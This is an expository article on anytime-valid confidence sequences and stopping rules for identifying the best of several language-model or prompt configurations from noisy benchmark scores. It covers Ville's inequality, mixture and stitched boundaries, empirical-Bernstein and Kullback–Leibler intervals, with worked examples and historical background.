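# Anytime-valid confidence sequences and LUCB stopping rules for identifying the best configuration

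## The evaluation problem and why repeated looks at the data cause errors

Best-configuration identification is the task of finding which of several candidates has the highest average score when an evaluator can judge them only by noisy test scores. The candidates may be language models, prompts for a single model, or agent set-ups (a model with its tools and instructions). Statisticians have worked on the problem since the 1950s. Researchers who study multi-armed bandits, a term that comes from a row of slot machines with unknown payouts, call it best-arm identification.

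Tests take time and money, so an evaluator would like to stop as soon as the answer is clear. Confidence sequences and a suitable stopping rule make this safe. Confidence sequences are intervals that stay valid however often someone inspects the data. A stopping rule, such as the one in the LUCB ("lower and upper confidence bounds") algorithm, determines from those intervals when to stop. Ordinary confidence intervals are unsuitable because their guarantee fails when the evaluator repeatedly checks the data to decide whether to stop.

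### The task and its terms

An evaluator has K configurations, which the bandit literature calls arms. In each test, called a pull or query, the evaluator picks a configuration, draws a question at random from a target population, and records a score between 0 and 1 for the configuration's answer. The score can be binary (right or wrong) or a grade on a finer scale.

The mean score of configuration i, written μᵢ, is its expected score on a randomly drawn question. Instead of μᵢ, the evaluator sees only the sample mean, which is the average of the scores recorded so far. We number the configurations so that μ₁ > μ₂ ≥ … ≥ μ_K. The gap is μ₁ − μ₂, the difference between the mean scores of the best and second-best configurations. The evaluator knows neither the numbering nor the gap at the start.

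A complete procedure needs a rule for choosing which configuration to test next, a rule for stopping, and a rule for naming a winner. Since the stopping rule depends on scores, the moment of stopping is random. Statisticians call this moment a stopping time if the decision to stop uses only the data seen so far. For example, the rule "stop once one configuration has led for fifty questions in a row" defines a stopping time. The point where the lead was largest in the whole run is not a stopping time, because nobody can identify it without seeing later scores.

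A procedure is δ-correct if the probability that it stops and names a wrong configuration is at most δ. This limit applies to the whole run, not to each check. Jamieson and Nowak, in *Best-arm Identification Algorithms for Multi-Armed Bandits in the Fixed Confidence Setting*, require it for every possible set of mean scores with a single best configuration. The procedure must therefore run longer when the top two mean scores are close, without being told that they are. A procedure that never stopped would also be δ-correct, so researchers look for δ-correct procedures that use few pulls.

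This goal is known as fixed confidence. The evaluator sets δ and lets the number of pulls vary, which suits a team that must publish a reliable ranking. A team with a thousand dollars of credit and a deadline has a fixed-budget problem instead. It sets the number of pulls and tries to make errors as rare as possible, and the confidence it reaches depends on the unknown means.

As a running example, take five configurations, A to E, with mean scores 0.72, 0.68, 0.60, 0.55 and 0.50, where each answer is scored right or wrong and the allowed error probability is δ = 0.05. E trails A by 0.22 and should be ruled out early, but B is hard to distinguish from A because the gap between them is only 0.04. If A and B each answer 100 separately drawn questions, the difference between their sample means has a standard error of about 0.065, which is larger than the gap, and B scores higher in roughly a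 quarter of such comparisons. An evaluator who names the current leader at that point will be wrong far more than 5% of the time.

### What an ordinary confidence interval guarantees

The usual remedy is to put an interval around each sample mean and wait until the intervals separate. For scores between 0 and 1 the simplest interval comes from Hoeffding's inequality. Let X̄ₙ be the average of n independent scores with mean μ. Then for any r > 0,

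P(|X̄ₙ − μ| ≥ r) ≤ 2·exp(−2nr²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to an error level α and solving for r gives the radius, or half-width, of the interval:

r = √( ln(2/α) / (2n) ).

The interval X̄ₙ ± r contains μ with probability at least 1 − α. The inequality depends on the scores' range, 0 to 1, but not on the shape of their distribution, and it holds at small n as well as large. With α = 0.05, the radius is 0.136 after 100 questions, 0.043 after 1,000 and 0.014 after 10,000. Halving the radius takes four times as many questions. Even at 1,000 questions, the radius for A alone exceeds the 0.04 difference between A and B.

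The guarantee applies to one value of n, chosen before the data arrive. If many evaluators each ask exactly 1,000 questions, at most 5% of them get an interval that misses μ. The guarantee does not cover an evaluator who checks the interval after every question and stops when it appears decisive. That evaluator's n depends on the scores, and the runs that stop at a given n are disproportionately those in which the sample mean has just strayed from μ. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) makes this point about benchmark testing, where an evaluator may wish to check the uncertainty after each query but a fixed-time interval has its coverage only at a pre-specified number of queries.

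In symbols, the difference is small to look at. Hoeffding's inequality gives

for each n separately, P(μ lies in interval n) ≥ 1 − α,

while an evaluator who may stop anywhere needs

P(μ lies in interval n for all n ≥ 1 at once) ≥ 1 − α.

Each interval may miss the true value in a different 5% of runs, so far more than 5% of runs can have at least one miss. A confidence sequence is a sequence of intervals that all contain the true value simultaneously with probability at least 1 − α. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018) prove in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* that this condition is equivalent to coverage of at least 1 − α at every stopping time, including one the evaluator chooses after looking at the data. Such guarantees are called anytime-valid.

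Hoeffding's interval is somewhat wider than a single look requires. For right-or-wrong scores with a mean of 0.5, the 95% interval extends about 2.7 standard errors to each side, so a single look at a large sample misses the true mean less than 1% of the time. This extra width delays the errors caused by repeated looks but doesn't prevent them. Howard and colleagues simulated 10,000 sequences of up to 100,000 fair coin flips and tracked the share of sequences in which each kind of interval had missed the true mean at least once. For fixed-time intervals, that share keeps growing as monitoring continues, while a confidence sequence keeps it below the stated 5%.

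### How fast the error grows

In 1969, Peter Armitage, Klim McPherson and Beverley Rowe calculated the probability of rejecting a true hypothesis at least once when it is tested at the 5% level after every new observation. Their results also apply to confidence intervals, because a test rejects a value exactly when the matching interval excludes it. Ludbrook's *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation* reprints their figures for normally distributed data and two-outcome data. Statistics in Seattle's *Weekend at Bernoulli’s* (2014) repeated the two-outcome case with 10,000 simulated runs for each probability.

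| Looks, one after each observation | Normal data | Two outcomes, calculated | Two outcomes, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19.4% | 5.5% | 5.7% |
| 20 | 24.8% | 10.7% | 10.0% |
| 50 | 32.0% | 17.1% | 17.3% |
| 100 | 37.4% | 22.7% | 22.7% |

The two-outcome column matters most for benchmarks with right-or-wrong scoring. If two configurations are equally good, then on the questions that only one of them gets right, the winner is a fair coin flip. The error starts lower than for normal data because the first five looks cannot produce a rejection at the 5% level. Even five heads in a row has a two-sided probability of 6.25%. The error then climbs much as it does for normal data, and in the simulation it reached 26% at 150 looks. With a test at the 1% level, it had passed 5% by the hundredth look.

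Successive looks share most of their data, which keeps the error rates from being higher. Ten independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false rejection 40% of the time, about twice the 19.4% in the table. The overlap slows the growth of the error rate but does not stop it at any level.

Herbert Robbins had already made that argument in a 1951 address. Robbins (1952), in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, considers an experimenter who samples normal observations with mean zero and variance one, and wants a statistician to reject the true hypothesis that the mean is zero. The standard test rejects when the sum of n observations exceeds a√n, for some constant a. With a = 3.09, the probability of a false rejection at any single n is about one in a thousand. But the law of the iterated logarithm, a theorem about the size of fluctuations in random sums, implies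 that the sum keeps coming close to √(2n·ln ln n). Because the factor √(2·ln ln n) grows without limit, it eventually exceeds any constant a. An experimenter who can keep sampling is therefore certain to reach an n at which the test rejects, and can stop there.

This certainty can take a very large number of observations to matter. The factor √(2·ln ln n) passes 1.96, the usual two-sided 5% threshold, at around 900 observations, but it passes 3.09 only near 10⁵¹. For an evaluator with a few thousand questions, the finite error rates in the table are the practical concern. The theorem still rules out fixing the problem just by choosing a larger constant while allowing unlimited looks.

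Repeating a two-sided fixed-level test until it declares a winner can badly violate δ-correctness. If two configurations were exactly equal, the test would still declare a winner eventually with probability 1, and by symmetry each would win half the time. A small enough difference between them barely changes this, so even an honest evaluator would name the worse configuration in close to half of all runs, whatever level is set for the individual tests.

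### Planned looks, and an objection

If the evaluator knows in advance how many looks there will be, a stricter threshold at each look can keep the overall error rate at the intended level. McPherson published a short table of such thresholds for clinicians in 1974. Gluud and Thorlund (2025), in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson’s 1974 article on sequential analysis of trial data*, recount the best-known entry: ten unadjusted looks raise a 5% error rate to nearly 20%, and testing at 1.07% each time brings it back to 5%. For twenty looks, Ludbrook gives a threshold of 0.8%. McPherson stressed that the protocol should fix the number and timing of the looks beforehand. This suits a drug trial whose monitoring committee meets on a schedule much better than an evaluator who scores answers continuously and cannot tell whether detecting the gap will take 500 questions or 50,000.

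Some statisticians have denied that repeated looks at the data are a problem. *The evolution of ways of deciding when clinical trials should stop recruiting* (Armitage, 2013), an interview about Armitage's career working on early stopping, discusses one of them, Frank Anscombe. In a 1963 review of Armitage's book on sequential trials, Anscombe wrote that "Sequential analysis is a hoax". He took the Bayesian view that conclusions should depend on the observations made, not on others that might have been made, so an experimenter may stop or continue at will. Armitage answered that he was not convinced researchers should turn their usually vague prior beliefs into numbers.

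The disagreement is partly about what the evaluator wants to claim. A Bayesian who stops at will reports a probability that depends on a prior. An evaluator who promises δ-correctness makes a claim about how often the procedure errs over many runs, for any set of means. The stopping rule affects that frequency whether or not it should affect belief, so an evaluator who makes this promise cannot use Anscombe's argument to justify ignoring the stopping rule.

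### From Wald to best-arm identification

Methods that allow continuous monitoring go back to wartime inspection of munitions. Armitage recalls that the idea was to take a small sample from a batch of fuses, pass or fail the batch if the result was clear, and sample further only in doubtful cases. Abraham Wald turned this idea into a general theory at Columbia University. Lai (2009), in *Martingales in Sequential Analysis and Time Series, 1945–1985*, traces this development from a restricted 1943 report to Wald's 1945 paper on the sequential probability ratio test.

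The test compares two fully specified hypotheses. After each observation, the analyst computes the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of all the data so far under the alternative hypothesis divided by their probability under the null, and stops when the ratio leaves a fixed range. If the null hypothesis is true, the probability that the ratio ever reaches an upper limit b is at most 1/b. A limit of 20 therefore keeps the false-rejection rate at or below 5%, however many times the analyst looks at the data. The test does not suit this problem well because the analyst must specify both hypotheses in advance, and an evaluator has no particular pair of mean scores in mind.

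Confidence sequences remove that restriction by covering every candidate value of the mean at once. Lai credits Donald Darling and Robbins with introducing the concept in 1967, using inequalities for martingales, the mathematical model of a fair game. Priority is not entirely clear, because Paulson (1969), in *Sequential Interval Estimation for the Means of Normal Populations*, finds the idea in chapter 10 of Wald's 1947 book. The paper also notes that Paulson's earlier papers had used such sequences to select one of a finite number of decisions, which is close to the evaluator's problem. Lai (1976), in *On Confidence Sequences*, constructed them for binomial data, such as right-or-wrong scores, and for other distributions. Lai also proved that, for a broad family of distributions, one construction method yields intervals that eventually shrink to the true value. Without that property, an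 evaluator could wait forever for two close configurations to separate.

The evaluator must decide when to stop and also what to test. In a 1951 address, Robbins posed an early version of the second problem, asking how a player should divide tosses between two coins of unknown bias when each head pays a dollar. The player wants to earn as much as possible along the way, whereas in best-arm identification only the final answer matters.

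Eyal Even-Dar, Shie Mannor and Yishay Mansour applied confidence intervals to the second goal in 2002 with successive elimination. The procedure tests all surviving configurations equally often and discards one as soon as its upper confidence bound falls below the lower bound of a leading rival. Their 2006 journal article, *Action Elimination and Stopping Conditions for the Multi-Armed Bandit and Reinforcement Learning*, showed that on the order of (K/ε²)·log(1/δ) pulls are enough to find, with probability at least 1 − δ, a configuration whose mean is within ε of the best. In the running example, either A or B would be acceptable at ε = 0.05, but only A at ε = 0.03. Jamieson and Nowak date the LUCB algorithms to 2012. According to Howard and colleagues, work on best-arm identification with fixed confidence revived interest in confidence sequences.

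## How a confidence sequence is built

With probability at least 1 − α, the intervals in a confidence sequence contain the true value at every sample size n in the same run. An ordinary confidence interval guarantees this probability only for each n separately, so the probability that a run has a miss at some n can exceed α.

The guarantee therefore holds at any moment the evaluator picks. If the interval misses μ at that moment, it misses μ at some n, which happens in at most a fraction α of runs. This argument does not depend on how the evaluator chose the moment, so Howard and colleagues prove the guarantee even for random times that are not stopping times, such as the point of the largest lead in the whole run.

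To build such intervals, it helps to follow the running sum of deviations from the true mean,

Sₙ = (X₁ − μ) + … + (Xₙ − μ) = n·(X̄ₙ − μ),

and to look for a curve u(n) that this sum rarely crosses at any time:

P(|Sₙ| ≥ u(n) for some n ≥ 1) ≤ α.

Dividing by n turns the curve into a radius, u(n)/n. The rest of the construction is a search for a low curve.

### Ville's inequality

The main tool is a result that the French mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939. It concerns test supermartingales. A test supermartingale is a process M₀, M₁, M₂, … that starts at 1, never goes below zero, and whose expected next value, given the past, is at most its present value. The wealth of a gambler who starts with one dollar, cannot borrow, and faces fair or unfavourable odds is an example. Ville's inequality limits the chance that the gambler ever becomes rich:

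P(Mₙ ≥ 1/α for some n) ≤ α.

The proof takes a few lines. Let τ be the first time the process reaches 1/α, and suppose the gambler stops playing at τ. Stopping cannot turn an unfavourable game into a favourable one, so the expected wealth at time n is still at most 1. In the runs where τ ≤ n, the gambler holds at least 1/α. Wealth is never negative in the other runs, so

1 ≥ E[wealth at time n] ≥ (1/α)·P(τ ≤ n).

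Hence P(τ ≤ n) ≤ α. This holds for every n, and letting n grow without limit gives the inequality.

Markov's inequality, the standard bound for a nonnegative quantity with a known average, gives the same α for a single n chosen in advance. Ville's inequality extends that bound to all n simultaneously without increasing α. The limit on Wald's likelihood ratio is a special case, because the ratio is a test supermartingale when the null hypothesis is true.

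### An interval from one exponential process

Bounded scores yield a test supermartingale through Hoeffding's lemma. For any score X between 0 and 1 with mean μ, and any real number λ,

E[exp(λ(X − μ))] ≤ exp(λ²/8).

Now define

Mₙ = exp(λSₙ − nλ²/8).

Each new score multiplies the process by exp(λ(Xₙ − μ) − λ²/8), and by the lemma this factor has an expected value of at most 1, given the past. So Mₙ is a test supermartingale, and Ville's inequality applies with the threshold 1/α. With probability at least 1 − α, the process stays below 1/α forever. Taking logarithms and dividing by λn, for a positive λ, gives

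X̄ₙ − μ < ln(1/α)/(λn) + λ/8 for all n at once.

This limits how far the sample mean can rise above μ, so it is a lower confidence bound for μ. The same argument with −λ gives an upper bound. An evaluator who wants both divides the error level between them and gets an interval with radius

r = ln(2/α)/(λn) + λ/8.

The evaluator does not know μ and so cannot compute Mₙ, but can build the interval by inversion. For every candidate value m between 0 and 1, the evaluator computes the process that would be a test supermartingale if m were the true mean, and rejects m when the process reaches the threshold. The remaining candidates form the interval. The process for the true mean reaches the threshold in at most a share α of runs, so the interval excludes the true mean at most that often.

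This interval's weakness is that the λ/8 term in its radius does not shrink as n grows. For a given n, the radius is smallest at λ = √(8·ln(2/α)/n), where it equals √(ln(2/α)/(2n)), the radius of Hoeffding's fixed-n interval. An evaluator can therefore match Hoeffding's radius at one planned sample size, n₀, and keep coverage at all other sizes, but the interval is wider than Hoeffding's at those sizes. At sample size c·n₀, its radius is (√c + 1/√c)/2 times Hoeffding's radius for the same sample size, which is 1.74 times at both n₀/10 and 10n₀.

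In the running example, the evaluator divides δ = 0.05 equally among five configurations, so each has α = 0.01. Choosing λ for 1,000 questions gives λ ≈ 0.206 and a radius of 0.051 at that size. The radius is 0.283 at 100 questions and 0.028 at 10,000, and it can never fall below 0.0257. Because A and B differ by only 0.04, their intervals will always overlap once their sample means have settled near 0.72 and 0.68, so an evaluator who waits for the intervals to separate will never stop.

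A large λ makes the process grow quickly when the sample mean is far from the candidate, but it also makes the penalty nλ²/8 grow quickly, which outweighs the growth from small differences. A small λ can detect small differences, but only after many samples. Every remedy for this problem uses more than one λ, explicitly or implicitly.

### A union bound over sample sizes

The crudest remedy chooses the best λ afresh at every n. It relies on the union bound, the fact that the probability of at least one of several events is no more than the sum of their probabilities. The evaluator gives sample size n an error level of α/(n(n + 1)). These levels add up to α over all n, so Hoeffding's intervals at those levels form a confidence sequence with radius

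r = √( ln(2n(n + 1)/α) / (2n) ).

The radius now shrinks to zero, at the rate √(ln n / n). The proof needs only Hoeffding's inequality, not a supermartingale. But at n = 1,000 and α = 0.01 the radius is 0.098, almost twice that of the fixed-n interval. The union bound is loose because it adds the chance of a miss at 1,000 scores to the chance of a miss at 1,001 as if the two never happened together, even though the two sample means share all but one of their scores.

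### Mixing over λ

A better method still uses Ville's inequality but averages M(λ) over many values of λ instead of using just one. If M(λ) is a test supermartingale for every λ, then so is its average over any probability distribution on λ that the evaluator fixes beforehand. In the gambling picture, the player divides the initial dollar among many strategies, each with its own λ, and the total wealth still obeys Ville's inequality. Howard and colleagues trace this method of mixtures to Ville and Wald. Robbins, with Donald Darling and David Siegmund, developed it into a general technique around 1970.

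With a normal distribution for λ, centred at zero with variance 4/k, the average has a closed form:

√(k/(n + k)) · exp(2Sₙ²/(n + k)).

Setting this equal to 1/α and solving for Sₙ gives the radius

r = √( (n + k) · ln( (n + k)/(kα²) ) ) / (2n).

The distribution covers both positive and negative λ, so the bound is two-sided without halving α. The sample size at which the bound is tightest relative to √n depends on k. For α = 0.01, that size is about 11.8 times k, so an evaluator who expects to need about 1,000 questions would set k to about 85. The radius at 1,000 questions is then 0.056, only 10% wider than the fixed-n radius.

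The evaluator needs only a rough guess of the sample size. Howard and colleagues calculate that, at α = 0.05, the normal mixture boundary lies about 3.0 standard deviations from zero at its target size and about 3.6 at a hundred times the target. They advise choosing a target on the low side, because the boundary loosens more slowly after the target than before it. They also show that some processes with tails no heavier than a normal distribution's cross the boundary with probability arbitrarily close to α, so lowering it at some sample sizes means raising it at others to keep the guarantee.

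### Stitching blocks together

Stitching applies the union bound to blocks of sample sizes instead of single sample sizes. Because neighbouring sample means are similar, one λ works well for a whole block, provided the largest n in the block is only a fixed multiple of the smallest. If each block is twice as long as the one before, about ten blocks cover the first thousand scores and about twenty cover the first million.

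A simple version comes from Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence*, who study how to choose among chatbots, routing rules and similar service set-ups when a language model scores the transcripts and people audit some of them. The bound runs on the quantity v = n/4, the largest variance that a sum of n independent scores between 0 and 1 can have. Block 0 holds all v up to 1, and block j holds the values from 2ʲ⁻¹ to 2ʲ. Block j receives the share wⱼ = 6/(π²(j + 1)²) of the error level, and these shares add up to 1. Within block j the boundary is flat, at height

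bⱼ = √( 2·2ʲ·ln(2/(αwⱼ)) ).

The proof is Ville's inequality once per block. Take λ = bⱼ/2ʲ. If Sₙ reaches bⱼ while v is in block j, then v is at most 2ʲ, and the exponential process is at least

exp(λbⱼ − λ²·2ʲ/2) = exp(bⱼ²/(2·2ʲ)) = 2/(αwⱼ).

By Ville's inequality, the probability of this crossing is at most αwⱼ/2. The same bound holds for a crossing on the negative side, and summing these bounds over both sides and all blocks gives α. The bound is called dyadic because each block is twice as long as the last. At n = 1,000, v is 250, which falls in block 8. The boundary height there is 72.2, so the radius is 72.2/1,000, or about 0.072.

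The iterated logarithm in such bounds comes from dividing the error level among the blocks. The index of the current block grows like ln n, so the block's share of the error level shrinks like 1/(ln n)². The radius depends on the logarithm of the reciprocal of that share, which grows like ln ln n.

Howard and colleagues replace the flat steps with sloping lines. They choose each line to be equally loose at the two ends of its block and then draw a smooth curve above all the lines. For blocks that double in length, the two-sided boundary is

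u(v) = 1.7·√( v·( ln ln(2v) + 0.72·ln(10.4/α) ) ), for v ≥ 1.

With v = n/4, the radius for scores between 0 and 1 is

r = 0.85·√( ( ln ln(n/2) + 0.72·ln(10.4/α) ) / n ), for n ≥ 4,

which is 0.070 at n = 1,000 and α = 0.01. The constants follow from two choices: the ratio between successive blocks, here 2, and the speed at which the error shares decline. Longer blocks mean fewer terms in the union bound, but each line then strays further from the ideal curve at the ends of its block. If the shares decline faster, more of the error level goes to early blocks, which tightens the bound at small n and loosens it later.

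### The limit from the law of the iterated logarithm

No further ingenuity can improve on the ln ln n. The law of the iterated logarithm, which Robbins used to show that a fixed-level test eventually rejects a true hypothesis, also limits how quickly the radius of a confidence sequence can shrink. For independent scores with standard deviation σ, the distance |X̄ₙ − μ| exceeds

(1 − ε)·σ·√( 2·ln ln n / n )

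at infinitely many n, with probability 1, however small the positive number ε. If the radius of an interval around the sample mean eventually stayed below this expression, the interval would miss the true mean infinitely often in practically every run. A confidence sequence may miss in at most a share α of runs. Its radius therefore cannot shrink faster than about √(ln ln n / n), and stitching achieves this rate.

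The stitched boundary's leading constant can come arbitrarily close to √2, the constant in the law of the iterated logarithm, if the blocks grow and the error shares decline slowly enough. But slower growth and decline raise the additive constant beside ln ln n, which widens the interval at the sample sizes an evaluator is likely to reach.

An interval with the best rate can still be wider than one with a slower rate at practical sample sizes. Between a thousand and a million scores, √(ln ln n) grows by 17% and √(ln n) by 41%, a difference that constant factors can easily outweigh. In a comparison by Howard and colleagues, the normal mixture, which has the slower rate √(ln n / n), stays below the stitched boundary over about three orders of magnitude. They advise against using the stitched formula in practice unless a simple closed form is vital. The law also concerns runs that never end.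 An evaluator who is certain to stop by a known sample size needs a guarantee only up to that point and can use a somewhat narrower interval.

### The radii compared

The table gives the radius for one configuration at α = 0.01. The single-λ bound and the mixture are both tuned for 1,000 questions.

| Construction | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 | n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding, one planned look | 0.163 | 0.051 | 0.016 | 0.005 |
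| Single λ | 0.283 | 0.051 | 0.028 | 0.026 |
| Union bound over every n | 0.269 | 0.098 | 0.034 | 0.012 |
| Normal mixture | 0.215 | 0.056 | 0.019 | 0.006 |
| Stitched | 0.214 | 0.070 | 0.023 | 0.007 |
| Dyadic | 0.245 | 0.072 | 0.030 | 0.009 |

Allowing for looks at any time widens the interval only modestly. At 1,000 questions, the mixture's radius is 10% larger than Hoeffding's, and the stitched bound's is 36% larger. With these settings, the mixture is narrower than the stitched bound from just over 100 questions to about 60 million, a range that covers almost any evaluation.

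Small differences in the radius can determine whether two intervals separate. Suppose that after 1,000 questions each, the sample means equal the true means, so A and C are 0.12 apart. Mixture intervals separate at a distance of 0.113, so the evaluator can rule C out. Stitched intervals still overlap, because they separate only at 0.140. None of the constructions separates A from B at this sample size.

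The radius of 0.072 at 1,000 questions makes the dyadic bound look tighter than it usually is. At that point v is 250, close to the end of a block that runs to 256, and a flat boundary is tightest at the end of its block. At 1,025 questions a new block begins, and the radius jumps from about 0.071 to 0.101. The evaluator can avoid this widening by using the intersection of all the intervals so far. If every interval contains μ, so does their intersection, so this running intersection is also a confidence sequence.

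The overlap is safe only if the mean score stays the same. If a provider changes the model behind an interface during a run, later intervals may drift away from earlier ones until the overlap is empty. Howard and colleagues consider the plain intervals more sensible when the mean may drift. Those intervals remain valid for the average of the mean scores so far, even as that average changes.

### How constants go wrong

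The formulas look alike, and an error in a constant is easy to miss because it hardly changes the numbers. For example, in the March 2026 version of their work on service systems, Ao and colleagues used the stitched boundary from Howard and colleagues with v = n/4, but left out the condition that v must be at least 1. The formula contains ln ln(2v), which becomes ln ln(n/2). This is undefined at n = 1 and n = 2, where the outer logarithm is taken of a negative number and of zero. At n = 3 the formula gives a number, but the theorem does not cover it because v is only 0.75. The formula is sound from the fourth score on.

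This matters little in practice, since no valid interval is very informative after three scores. It still matters for an algorithm that computes its intervals after testing each configuration once, as the one by Ao and colleagues does. Their November version instead uses the dyadic bound, which is valid from the first score. At α = 0.01, its radius after one score is 3.4, which rules out nothing on a scale from 0 to 1, and it takes sixteen scores to fall to 0.5. Applying the stitched formula to doubled scores would also have fixed the problem. For doubled scores, v equals n, so ln ln(2n) replaces ln ln(n/2). The radius is then defined from the first score, and at n = 1,000 it rises only from 0.070 to 0.071.

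The main text of the March version also sets the wrong error levels. Each configuration has two intervals, one for the automatic judge's average score and one for the correction from human audits. The proof in the appendix requires an error level of δ/(2K) for each interval, but the main text gives each one δ/K. If a reader follows the main text with δ = 0.05, the proof only guarantees an error probability of at most 10%. In the running example, the correct interval for the judge's score is less than 4% wider at 1,000 questions, a difference too small to notice in a plot. The actual error rate was probably still below 5%, because bounds of this kind are conservative, but the proof doesn't guarantee it. The November version sets the levels correctly.

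One-sided and two-sided constants are also easy to confuse. Howard and colleagues give the stitched boundary with 5.2/α for a crossing on one side and 10.4/α for a crossing on either side. Using 5.2 in a two-sided interval gives a radius of 0.068 instead of 0.070 and doubles the error probability that the theorem allows. The dyadic formula already includes the factor of 2 for both sides, so halving α again would widen the interval unnecessarily.

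The value of v also depends on the range of the scores. For scores between a and b, v is n·(b − a)²/4, which equals n/4 when scores lie between 0 and 1. The difference between two configurations' scores on one question lies between −1 and 1, so v equals n and the radius is about twice as large. Using n/4 for these differences makes the intervals about half as wide as they should be. If v = n is used for scores between 0 and 1, the radius doubles, and reaching the same precision requires about four times as many questions. All these bounds are based on the largest variance the range permits. When a configuration is nearly always right or nearly always wrong, its scores vary much less, and variance-adaptive or betting bounds can use that to give narrower intervals.

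### Why adaptive choice of the next test is safe

So far the scores have come from a single configuration, one after another. An evaluator comparing several configurations uses the results so far to choose which one to test next, and may stop testing some of them, temporarily or permanently. The number of scores for each configuration is then random and depends on the scores themselves.

The construction copes with this if one follows every configuration's process round by round. Let Nᵢ(t) be the number of times the evaluator has tested configuration i in the first t rounds, and let Sᵢ(t) be the sum of the deviations of its scores from μᵢ. The process is

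Mᵢ(t) = exp(λSᵢ(t) − λ²Nᵢ(t)/8).

If the evaluator tests another configuration in round t, Sᵢ and Nᵢ do not change, so Mᵢ keeps its value. If the evaluator tests configuration i, Mᵢ is multiplied by a factor whose expected value, given the past, is at most 1. Either way, the expected next value of Mᵢ is at most its current value. Mᵢ is therefore a test supermartingale under any rule for choosing the next configuration, and Ville's inequality gives the same bound as before. In the gambling picture, a player cannot make an unfavourable game favourable by choosing which rounds to sit out.

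Ao and colleagues use this argument for their intervals and point out that it does not assume a configuration ever reaches a given number of tests. An argument about "the thousandth score of configuration E" would be less reliable, because E may never receive a thousandth test, and whether it does depends on its earlier scores. This dependence can bias the sample mean, which tends to stay too low if a configuration starts badly and the evaluator therefore tests it less. The interval around that mean still covers the true value at the stated rate.

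The argument requires the evaluator to choose the configuration before seeing the new question, and to draw the question at random from the target population. If the evaluator reads the questions first and sends the easy ones to a favourite model, the expected score changes, and the factor for that round may then exceed 1 on average. If the type of question is known before the choice, Ao and colleagues suggest estimating the mean score within each type and weighting the estimates by each type's share of the target population.

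To cover all K configurations together, the evaluator builds each confidence sequence at α = δ/K and applies the union bound once more. With probability at least 1 − δ, all K sequences then contain their true means in every round. This holds even if the configurations' scores are dependent, so the evaluator may test several configurations on the same question.

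## Narrower intervals from variance, betting and finite test sets

Hoeffding-type bounds allow for a variance of 0.25, the largest that scores between 0 and 1 can have. A configuration that answers 95% of questions correctly has a variance of only 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. The number of questions needed for a given radius is roughly proportional to the variance, so a bound that adapted perfectly to the variance would need about 81% fewer questions. At A's accuracy of 72%, the variance is 0.20, and such a bound would need only about 19% fewer.

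### The empirical-Bernstein confidence sequence

An empirical-Bernstein bound replaces the worst-case variance with one measured from the scores. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, build a confidence sequence of this kind before turning to betting. Let gᵢ be a guess of the mean after i scores, for example (½ + X₁ + … + Xᵢ)/(i + 1), which starts at 0.5. The evaluator adds up how far each score falls from the guess made just before it:

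Vₙ = (X₁ − g₀)² + (X₂ − g₁)² + … + (Xₙ − gₙ₋₁)².

For a λ between 0 and 1, let ψ(λ) = −ln(1 − λ) − λ, which is close to λ²/2 when λ is small. The new process is

Mₙ = exp(λSₙ − ψ(λ)Vₙ).

The proof that it is a test supermartingale uses the inequality exp(λy − ψ(λ)y²) ≤ 1 + λy, which holds for every y ≥ −1. With y = X − g, where X is the next score and g the current guess, the right-hand side has expected value 1 + λ(μ − g), which is at most exp(λ(μ − g)). Multiplying both sides by exp(λ(g − μ)) shows that the factor for one more score has an expected value of at most 1. This holds for any guess based on earlier scores, so a bad guess widens the interval but cannot invalidate it.

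Ville's inequality then gives an interval around the sample mean with radius

r = ( ln(2/α) + ψ(λ)Vₙ ) / (λn).

At α = 0.01 and 1,000 questions, with 95% accuracy and λ = 0.36, the empirical-Bernstein radius is about 0.026. Hoeffding's bound would need about 3,900 questions to match it, even with a single planned look. The empirical-Bernstein interval therefore uses 74% fewer questions. The reduction is 79% at 10,000 questions and approaches 81% as λ shrinks and ψ(λ) gets closer to λ²/2. Adapting to the variance can also widen the interval. For a configuration with 50% accuracy, the empirical-Bernstein radius at 1,000 questions is 0.055, compared with 0.051 for Hoeffding's bound.

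The best λ depends on the unknown variance, but λ may change from one question to the next if each value depends only on earlier scores. Statisticians call such a choice predictable. The centre of the interval becomes an average of the scores weighted by λᵢ, and the radius becomes

r = ( ln(2/α) + Σψ(λᵢ)(Xᵢ − gᵢ₋₁)² ) / Σλᵢ.

*On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) gives the choice λᵢ = √(2·ln(2/α)/(n·v)) for a planned sample size n, where v is the variance estimated from the earlier scores. An evaluator with no planned size replaces n with i·ln(i + 1) and caps λᵢ at a value such as one half.

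### Kullback–Leibler intervals for right-or-wrong scores

When every answer is right or wrong, the mean determines the whole distribution, and the evaluator can use exact probabilities instead of a bound on them. Suppose a configuration gets s of n questions right. If its accuracy were m, the probability of the observed sequence of answers would be mˢ(1 − m)ⁿ⁻ˢ. The average of this probability over all accuracies from 0 to 1, equally weighted, is 1/((n + 1)·C(n, s)), where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s questions out of n. The average divided by the probability under m is a likelihood ratio, and it is a test supermartingale if m is the true accuracy. The evaluator therefore keeps m in the interval as long as

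C(n, s)·mˢ(1 − m)ⁿ⁻ˢ > α/(n + 1).

In words, m survives while the chance of exactly s right answers under m exceeds α/(n + 1).

Taking logarithms brings in the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how hard it is to mistake one accuracy for another:

kl(a, b) = a·ln(a/b) + (1 − a)·ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

The condition becomes n·kl(X̄ₙ, m) < ln(1/α) + cₙ, where cₙ = ln((n + 1)·C(n, s)·X̄ₙˢ(1 − X̄ₙ)ⁿ⁻ˢ) grows only like half the logarithm of n. Pinsker's inequality gives kl(a, b) ≥ 2(a − b)², and replacing kl(a, b) with this lower bound produces a Hoeffding-type radius. The two quantities are close near 50%, but at X̄ₙ = 0.95 and m = 0.916 the divergence is nearly four times as large as the lower bound, so the kl condition excludes 0.916 much sooner than a Hoeffding-type bound would.

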